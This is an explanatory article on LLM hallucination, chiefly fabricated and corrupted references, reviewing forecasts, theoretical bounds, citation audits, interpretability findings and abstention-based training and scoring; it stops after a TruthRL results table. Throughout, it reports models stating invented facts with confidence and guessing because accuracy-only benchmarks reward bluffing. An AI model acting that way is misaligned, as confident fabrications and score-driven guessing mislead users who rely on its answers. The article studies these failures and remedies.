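# Whether current methods can fix LLM hallucination: fabricated references and the errors that remain

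## What is claimed, and what counts as a hallucinated reference

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. The best-known kind is a reference to a scientific paper, court case or web page that does not exist. Lawyers have filed such references in court and scientists have published them. Researchers disagree about whether developers can already stop models from hallucinating, but much of the disagreement arises because people use "hallucination" for several different errors and mean different things when they call it fixable.

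### Basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a text. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its predictions more closely fit an enormous body of text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Without outside help, the trained model has no documents to consult and answers only from its parameters, which researchers call answering from memory.

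Retrieval supplies information the model has not memorized. Software searches the web or a database and places the results in the prompt, next to the user's question. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania explains in Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* that this does not change the model and only adds context for it to work from.

A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that it does not know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three chatbots did not abstain. In November 2025 the researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked each chatbot what PGGB stands for. The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek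 answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

### Four ways for a citation to fail

A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" as a 2023 article by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched the major bibliographic databases for *GhostCite*, a large audit of computer science references, and found no such article. The reference is fabricated, and it is typical in that each part looks plausible on its own. According to *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), fabricated references usually combine surnames that sound right for the field, a respectable venue, and a title close enough to real ones to seem familiar.

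If the article did exist, but Brown had published it in 2021 with somebody else, the reference would be corrupted, meaning that it leads to a real work but gets the details wrong. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a real case, also from NeurIPS 2025. A reference to a paper on a reasoning test called MuSR left out two of the paper's authors, added someone who was not an author, and listed a 2023 conference instead of the different 2024 conference where the paper appeared.

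A citation is unsupported if every detail of the reference is right but the source doesn't support the claim. This would be the case if a sentence credited Brown and Wilson with showing that their watermarks survive when a compiler rewrites the code, which they never tested. The remaining failure is the invented quotation, such as a sentence quoted from Brown and Wilson that they never wrote. OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) records that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* went to print with fabricated and misattributed quotations from ChatGPT and Claude.

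These failures tend to occur together. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's running database of court decisions, lists ten items of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous.

Estimates of how common each failure is depend on who looked and what method they used. Ansari sorted 100 bad references from NeurIPS 2025 and classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four more had a working identifier for an unrelated paper, so a reader who clicked the link would find a real publication and might not check further. But the sample came from GPTZero, a detection company whose tool flags references it cannot trace. The sample would therefore miss real papers cited for things they do not say, and it cannot show how common such unsupported citations are. Researchers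 who match chatbot citations against known studies get a different mix. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), on the literature behind medical questions, reports 232 citations with wrong details and only 23 that led to no real publication.

People can make any of these errors without a language model, so a bad reference in print does not by itself prove that a model wrote it. For example, Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper, older than ChatGPT, that cites a real article under a title it never had.

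### Three claims under one word

"Hallucination is largely fixable" can mean that a model can answer reliably from memory (the memory claim). It can mean that a system with search and automatic checking can remove fabricated references, whatever its model would have written unaided (the system claim). Or it can mean that developers can eliminate every kind of hallucination (the total claim). Evidence for one claim is of little use in judging the others.

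The early forecasts did not separate them. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded on American television that nobody in the field had solved the problem (Fortune, 2023). Two months later Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told an audience in Delhi that it would be in "a much, much better place" within "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*). This is about as close as a prominent figure has come to claiming a complete fix. Amin Ahmad, technology chief of Vectara, which sells retrieval software, was more careful. Around the end of 2023 he expected hallucinations to be "largely solved" in 12 to 18 months, but explained that he meant fewer than a person would make: "I don't mean zero" (Fast Company Middle East, *How AI companies are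 trying to solve the LLM hallucination problem*).

In April 2024 Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, predicted that hallucination would be fixed "within a year". He told a panel covered by Fortune (2024) that models are well calibrated straight after pretraining, meaning that the confidence they assign to an answer matches how often such answers are right. He said that later training on human preferences spoils this calibration. His view is the purest form of the memory claim, that the knowledge is already in the model and developers only have to stop destroying it.

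All three deadlines had passed by the middle of 2025. That September, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) still described hallucinations as a fundamental challenge for every large language model. Habib was therefore wrong, and Altman was wrong that people would lose interest in the subject. Altman's prediction of a "better place" has held up, since Kalai and colleagues report that rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Ahmad's forecast is hard to judge because he never said how often a person hallucinates.

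Other researchers were less optimistic and thought hallucination was inherent to language models. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." She argued that a language model only ever produces likely strings of words, which are true only by chance. She also made a testable prediction that as models improve, the remaining errors will be the obscure ones, which readers are least likely to notice. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, from April 2024, describes a mathematical proof by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli that for any language model there are computable functions it cannot learn, so it must hallucinate somewhere. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University did not dispute the proof but found it too broad to be of much use. It concerns problems at the edge of what a model can learn, and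 models also make mistakes on easy requests.

Kambhampati wanted developers to put models into "an architecture with verifiers", whether human or automatic. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT as a product, had told Fast Company Middle East that hallucination would constrain the core model for a while, but that OpenAI could do a lot in the product around it. A leading critic and a leading vendor thus both doubted the memory claim, at least for the time being, and put their hopes in something like the system claim.

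Since September 2025, OpenAI has held that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. In the same statement, OpenAI concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. Newspapers drew the opposite conclusion from the research, typically under headlines like The Star's *Chatbots cannot stop making up fake facts, OpenAI researchers admit* (2025). The two accounts don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's claim is weaker than it sounds, because a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and nobody would use it. It is still unclear how many good answers a model must give up to avoid the bad ones.

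Two OpenAI models give some idea of how abstaining more often affects errors and correct answers. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and still got 26% wrong. That is a large drop in errors, and the share of correct answers fell only from 24% to 22%.

In 2026, researchers have come to disagree more about models' memory but less about references. In *Nature* that April, Kalai and colleagues blamed hallucination on the way developers train and grade models and denied that it is an inherent deficiency. They accepted, though, that a neural network is less reliable for references than a plain database of publication titles. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models and concluded that invented references are a fundamental limitation of what models know about the literature. Neither view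 counts against the system claim, which does not depend on the model's memory.

That claim also has critics. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database can still garble a correct record while copying it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models invented web addresses even when they had genuine search results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated despite retrieval. These findings are evidence against relying on search alone, but the system claim also includes a check on the output.

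### Why published rates run from under 1% to over 90%

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that earlier studies found fabrication rates from 18% to 95%. Other figures are far lower, but these differences don't usually come from counting errors.

| Source | What the researchers examined | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models listing references in computer science | references generated | 14% to 95% invalid |
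| Xu and colleagues | papers at eight conferences, 2020–2025 | papers | 1.07% with an invalid reference |
| Xu and colleagues | the same papers | references | 0.03% invalid |
| UNC Law Library | legal research tools with retrieval | answers | 17% to 33% |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | models with web search results | web addresses cited | 3% to 13% fabricated |
| *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* | chatbots finding medical studies | citations matched to a real study | 3.0% with wrong details |
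| Fast Company Middle East | models summarising a supplied text, late 2023 | summaries | 3% to 27% |

Both extremes come from a single study, in which Xu and colleagues asked each model for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time on a given branch of computer science. A model that followed the instruction could not abstain or return a shorter list. The hallucination rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek's model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Turning on web search, together with a prompt to reason step by step, made no consistent difference, so models with access to search evidently don't always look up each reference. Xu and colleagues call the figures a controlled baseline and warn against taking them for rates in ordinary use. The models date from December 2024 to September 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

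The low figures measure invalid references that remained in print after authors and reviewers had done their work, not how often a chatbot invents a source. Much of this material was published before ChatGPT existed. The audit confirmed 739 of about 2.2 million references as invalid. The average paper had 39 references, so the rate per paper is about thirty times the rate per reference.

The choice of denominator can also mislead within a single result. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini is 26% of all questions, but 54% of the questions it chose to answer. Somebody reading one of the model's answers should care about the 54%, though the 26% may matter when deciding whether to deploy it.

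The checking program in *GhostCite* compares only titles, so it counts a reference with the right title but the wrong authors as valid. A stricter program would have reported higher rates of hallucinated references for the same output.

### When an error is easy to fix

An error is easy to fix when three conditions are met: a record outside the model settles the question, the system can consult that record, and a program can check the output against it without judging what a text means.

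Fabricated references come close to meeting all three, because journals publish their contents, databases collect them, and a program can search for a title. Corrupted references come nearly as close, as long as the program compares every field and not just the title, which is the part models most often get right, according to the BibTeX study.

No database is complete, so a missing entry may only mean that nobody indexed the work. An entry doesn't prove that the work exists, either. Xu and colleagues investigated a reference to a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered hardware. Google Scholar lists the article only because other papers cite it. The volume and page numbers do not fit the journal, and no copy could be found. A program that relied on the listing would have accepted the reference.

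A program can check for an invented quotation by searching the source for the words, but the source may be hard to obtain if it is a printed book, an article behind a paywall, or an interview with no transcript. The article cited for an unsupported claim is often easy to open, but a person or another model has to read it and decide whether it supports the sentence, and may decide wrongly. For some questions, such as the birthday of a private person who has never made it public, there is no record to check, so the only correct output is "I don't know."

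## Why models invent references

A model that answers from memory may state a falsehood because the true fact never appeared in its training data, or because the fact appeared many times and the model still failed to retain it. Invented references seem to come mostly from failed retention, and this is the main theoretical reason to think developers can get rid of them.

The 2025 preprint of the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, contains two examples that look similar. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three made one up. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", while DeepSeek and Llama gave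 other titles and wrongly placed him at Harvard and MIT. His birthday may well be missing from the training data, but his dissertation is a public document that library catalogues and publication lists usually mention.

### Why imitation leads to errors

The preprint's central theorem is that, for a model straight after pretraining, writing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from errors. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones. The theorem holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

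Suppose that the plausible statements on some subject divide into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. The model gives each statement a probability. Its error rate is the total probability of the statements in E, or how often it would produce an error if it wrote freely. The researchers then turn the model into a classifier and test it. Half the test items are valid statements, which turn up as often as they do in the training text, and half are random errors. The classifier accepts an item if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The misclassification rate is the share of items that it gets wrong. The theorem is:

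error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives to the same statements.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier labels an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so will write it at least that often. If the classifier labels a valid statement as an error, the model must give that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives the statements below this threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. At most |V| of them are valid, and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for no more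 than |V|/|E| of that total and the rest falls on errors. The factor of two appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

For example, if a model always names a date when asked for a birthday it has never seen, and has no information about which one is right, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The theorem then gives the model a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

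All this depends on δ being small. The researchers argue that pretraining makes it small, because if a model gave the likelier statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training favors such improvements. Measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. Its confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for preferred answers.

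Raza Habib's forecast that hallucination would be gone within a year was also based on pretrained models being well calibrated. On this analysis, he was right about the calibration but drew the wrong conclusion. A calibrated model that doesn't know a birthday spreads its guesses over the whole year. Each guess has suitably low confidence, but nearly all of them are false, so calibration only helps if something makes the model abstain when its confidence is low.

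A model can have a high misclassification rate even when it isn't missing any facts about the world. The preprint also reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes it bad at counting individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. The preprint classes such cases as "poor models", and an invented reference may have more in common with this counting error than with the birthday example.

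### Facts that appear only once

Applying the theorem to birthdays in general requires knowing how often a model will face a birthday that was absent from its training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of probability. The chance that the next thing will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of things seen exactly once. If 20 of the first 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

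Facts that appear exactly once in the training data are called singletons, and the singleton rate is their number divided by N, the number of training examples. For arbitrary facts, where knowing one person's answer is no help with the next person's, the researchers prove that with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term matters only for small datasets, since it is 12 percentage points for a million examples but only half a point for a billion. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

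Singletons, the birthdays that appear only once in the training data, matter because they indicate how many other birthdays are missing from it. The model may still reproduce the singletons correctly.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that left out questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the general form of their bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training data grow too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from them. A further assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen facts removes this problem. The problem is minor for references, because the number of plausible titles that nobody has used is enormous.

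*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the prediction in simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The theorem allows this because greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the bound on the hallucination rate.

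*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that one can estimate hallucination rates from simple counts in the training data if the model is well calibrated. Chatbots get further training that tends to harm calibration, so we shouldn't expect such counts to give their hallucination rates directly.

### Why published works should be an exception

Based on the singleton bound alone, models should rarely invent papers. Kalai and Vempala point out that people publish to be read. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes that compete to be complete. Very few publications other than the newest would then be singletons, so there would be no statistical reason for a model to make up titles.

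Models do invent references, so there must be another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity. A model may have many more parameters than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to hold everything else it has learned. Unlike a database, a model doesn't keep each title as a separate record that a program can copy exactly, so it has to predict the reference piece by piece. The *Nature* article likewise calls a neural network less reliable for references than a database of titles.

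Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. The model returned an invented reference, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Niimi traced two of the surnames, the opening of the title and the journal name to different real publications. The rest of the title and the numbers in the reference were made up.

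If the capacity explanation is right, the correct titles are in the training text, so a developer could compile a list of them and let the model consult it while writing. Kalai and Vempala say their analysis justifies this, even if the list contains nothing new. This is why invented references are fixable in principle, even if no model ever memorizes the literature.

The argument about references is informal, however. Kalai and Vempala reasoned about how often works are likely to be mentioned, but did not count mentions in real training data. Developers also remove duplicates from that data, so ten copies of a publication list may count for little more than one. The argument covers only titles, and volume and page numbers seldom appear outside the reference lists of other papers, as Niimi observes. A paper whose title is mentioned often may therefore still have page numbers that rarely appear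 in the training data.

### How well models remember real papers

If models store references badly, they should do better on papers that appeared more often in their training data, but still make mistakes on papers that are far from singletons. Niimi's main experiment supports both predictions. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, to name five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 were corrupted, and 17 matched no known paper. The prompt allowed the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but not to explain itself or decline.

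Niimi measured how closely each reference to a real paper matched the true record and compared this similarity with the paper's citation count, a stand-in for how often the training data mention it. Similarity had a strong correlation (0.75) with the logarithm of the count, rising about as much from 100 to 1,000 citations as from 10 to 100. This result probably applies more to well-known papers than to the literature as a whole, because the model chose which papers to name and half of them had more than 818 citations.

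Niimi also identifies two thresholds. GPT-4.1 starts to shift from improvising references to recalling them when a paper has around 90 citations, and it recalls them almost perfectly from 1,248 citations. These numbers don't deserve much weight, because they rest on about 80 references from one model, and 1,248 is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group. GPT-4.1 also made errors on much more heavily cited papers. For example, it gave the wrong year and venue for the 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations.

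Some invented references are hard to blame on missing data. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which is the title of neither paper. Niimi suggests that when several famous papers have similar titles and authors, the model blends them. More mentions in the training data might not help much, because they would also reinforce the competing titles.

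Some parts of a reference are easier to recall than others. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right more often as a paper's citations increased, and this improvement began at fairly low counts. Co-authors and journals were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year did not improve with citations. Niimi thinks that the model guesses a year in which the topic was popular, but the prompt may also explain the errors. It specified "recent" papers and included a sample record with the year 2023, and GPT-4.1 put 2023 on all four of the references that Niimi analyses as representative errors.

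Naser (2026) ran a much larger audit, covering more subjects and models, in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Naser gave ten commercial models the same prompts and collected 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Some prompts asked for "recent and influential" works and others for "seminal and foundational" ones. A program searched three scholarly databases for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the score for the title and the rest for the authors and year. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated, then repeated the count with a looser cut-off of 65.

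| Model | Hallucinated, cut-off 80 | Hallucinated, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

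The looser column gives the better estimate of fabricated references. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. The hallucination rate over all ten models falls from about 42% of references to about 17% with the looser cut-off, and even the 17% includes corrupted versions of real titles. Only about 2.5% of all references resembled nothing in the databases. So most of the hallucination in the headline figures is distortion, as in Niimi's sample.

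The differences between subjects fit the idea that exposure matters. With the stricter cut-off, the rate was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, where researchers post their papers freely online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals. Every model also did worse when the prompt asked for recent works, which fits Kalai and Vempala's exception for new publications. The size of that effect is less certain than its direction, because the rates Naser reports, 74.1% for recent works and 55.0% for seminal ones, are both well above the overall rate.

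Model size seems to matter too. At both cut-offs, Llama 4 Maverick hallucinated less than the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5-mini less than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell steeply from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. Most of these are their developers' cheaper models, so flagship models of the same period may hallucinate less.

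The 13 models in *GhostCite* varied even more, from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95%. Naser's looser cut-off also gives about 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1, though the agreement may be a coincidence because the requests were different. The singleton rate for published papers seems unlikely to differ by a factor of six between developers, even though they do not all train on the same text. The spread more plausibly comes from model size and what developers did after pretraining.

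Both audits used prompts that required references. Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that prompts cause the hallucination and that it is not intrinsic to the models. But the control shows only that these models don't give references unless asked. Users who want references have to ask for them, and then the gaps in the model's memory matter again.

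Naser gave each model its prompts three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. A model is more likely to repeat a title it recalls than one it improvises. The models therefore have some information about which of their references are real, even though they present them all with the same confidence.

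### When a familiar name overrides a refusal

With such information, a model could decline more often than it does. One reason it doesn't is that developers train and test models with scores that reward guessing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, found another by tracing the internal activity of the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features makes the model respond that it can't answer, and is active by default when a user asks a question. Another group responds to familiar names and suppresses the first. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features in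 the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

A model can recognize a person's name without knowing the requested fact about them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Karpathy's name had apparently suppressed the refusal, and the model then produced a paper that fit his field. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined to name a paper.

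This evidence comes from a few prompts to one small model, and the tracing method captures only part of the model's activity. Still, artificially switching on the features changed the answer, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The result also makes the problem look easier to fix than a general lack of knowledge would be. The default refusal already exists, and developers would need to tie it to whether the model has information about the particular work, not just the author.

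### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The proof by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli seems to rule out any complete fix. It uses diagonalization, an old mathematical method. For any model, one can define a "truth" under which the correct answer to each question differs from the model's, so the model is wrong every time. This truth is a computable function, because a computer can work it out by running the model and changing its answer.

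The argument extends to an endless list of models. Suppose the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. The tenth model is then wrong about the tenth question and every later one. Further training does not help, because each new version of a model is also on the list.

The proof shows that no computer program, whether a language model, a search engine or a pocket calculator, can answer every possible question correctly. It does not estimate how often models hallucinate on questions that people ask, and it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the model. But whether a journal published a certain article in 2018 does not depend on what a model says about it. The literature up to a given day is also finite, so a program with a complete list could correctly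 say whether any title is on it.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends partly on how it is defined. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count any answer that differs from the correct one, so "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever a real answer exists. OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods, so it can hold that hallucinations are not inevitable. Its preprint describes a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to handle questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to any question they can't answer. This program never states a falsehood, but Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's proof still applies to it because it leaves most questions unanswered.

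So the reply refutes the claim that every program must state falsehoods, but it doesn't show that a model can avoid them and stay as useful as a chatbot. By the classification theorem, when a subject includes facts that a model cannot learn, the model must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ to make no errors. Developers therefore have to move it away from imitating its training text. The preprint also cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid output or misses some valid output.

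Naser's audit may already show something like this conflict. GPT-5-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, but it gave about half as many references as most other models, and the real ones had a median of 1,036 citations. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest rates at the looser cut-off, also gave the least cited papers, with medians of around 360. The typical paper in these fields has between 50 and 100 citations. A model that cites only papers it can reproduce reliably will invent fewer references, but it will mostly recommend papers that everybody in the field already knows.

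## Teaching models to say they do not know

A model can avoid inventing a reference by declining to give one. Developers can train models to do this in several ways, but most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing, and a model that declines more often also withholds some correct answers.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model is right with probability q, a guess earns q points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever q is above zero.

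Ranking models by accuracy favors guessing over abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 600 and scores 40%. The other guesses, gets 60 of them right and scores 46%, so it ranks higher despite giving 540 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a "fair" answer that may contain hallucinations, so a model can still score higher by bluffing than by admitting uncertainty. The researchers doubt that separate hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmark scores favor guessing, because developers use those scores to choose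 training data and model versions.

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average:

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L = q(1 + L) − L

A guess scores above zero on average only if the model's chance of being right, q, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the number of points lost for an error. Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. A penalty of one point gives a threshold of 50%, three points 75%, and nine points 90%. For example, a model that is 60% sure of an answer should abstain when errors lose three points, because a guess would score 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points on average. An examiner can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving t points for abstaining, since this only shifts and rescales the scores.

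The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore do well under open rubrics and still guess too often in ordinary use.

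### Answering twice and abstaining on disagreement

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four frontier models to find out how scoring affects the case for using one. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then compared its two answers. If they agreed, it gave the first one; otherwise, it said "I don't know". The method relies on models repeating what they recall more consistently than what they make up, which Naser also found with references.

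The researchers report accuracy and a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the wrong answers:

| Model | Right, answering once | Right, with the check | Wrong, answering once | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
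| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the four models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point per error, the check raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28.

Stating the penalty in the question helped even without a second answer. Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told that an error would lose as many points as a correct answer would gain, and the check raised it to 0.26. Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 0.43 to 0.46 when told the rule, but reached 0.55 with the check.

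Kalai and colleagues also report that with open rubrics the remedy improved plain accuracy, from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. They used a different method in that case. Under instructions never to abstain, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Abstaining when the answers disagreed could not have raised accuracy, because replacing an answer with "I don't know" never adds a correct one.

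The models mostly abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero when answering once, so they would have done better to decline every question.

A rerun of OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA gives some idea of the answers a model withholds when it abstains. Without special instructions, the model declined 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. Told to always make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. The extra guesses added about 6 percentage points of correct answers and 56 of errors. Only about one in ten was right, so the model had mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly.

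### Rewarding abstention during training

Answering twice and comparing the results takes three requests instead of one. Training the model to abstain by itself avoids the extra requests, and researchers have mostly tried this with reinforcement learning.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each correct answer receives +1, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −1. With these rewards, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely.

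If the group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the rewards are 0 and −1 and the average is −0.5. The abstention is above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If the other answer is correct instead, the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The usual training scheme gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from the first pair. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way soon almost stopped abstaining.

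They tested Llama on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both from memory and with search results in the prompt:

| Training | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | With search results: right | With search results: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| Reward that favors abstaining over errors | 38.7% | 16.3% | 56.6% | 19.4% |

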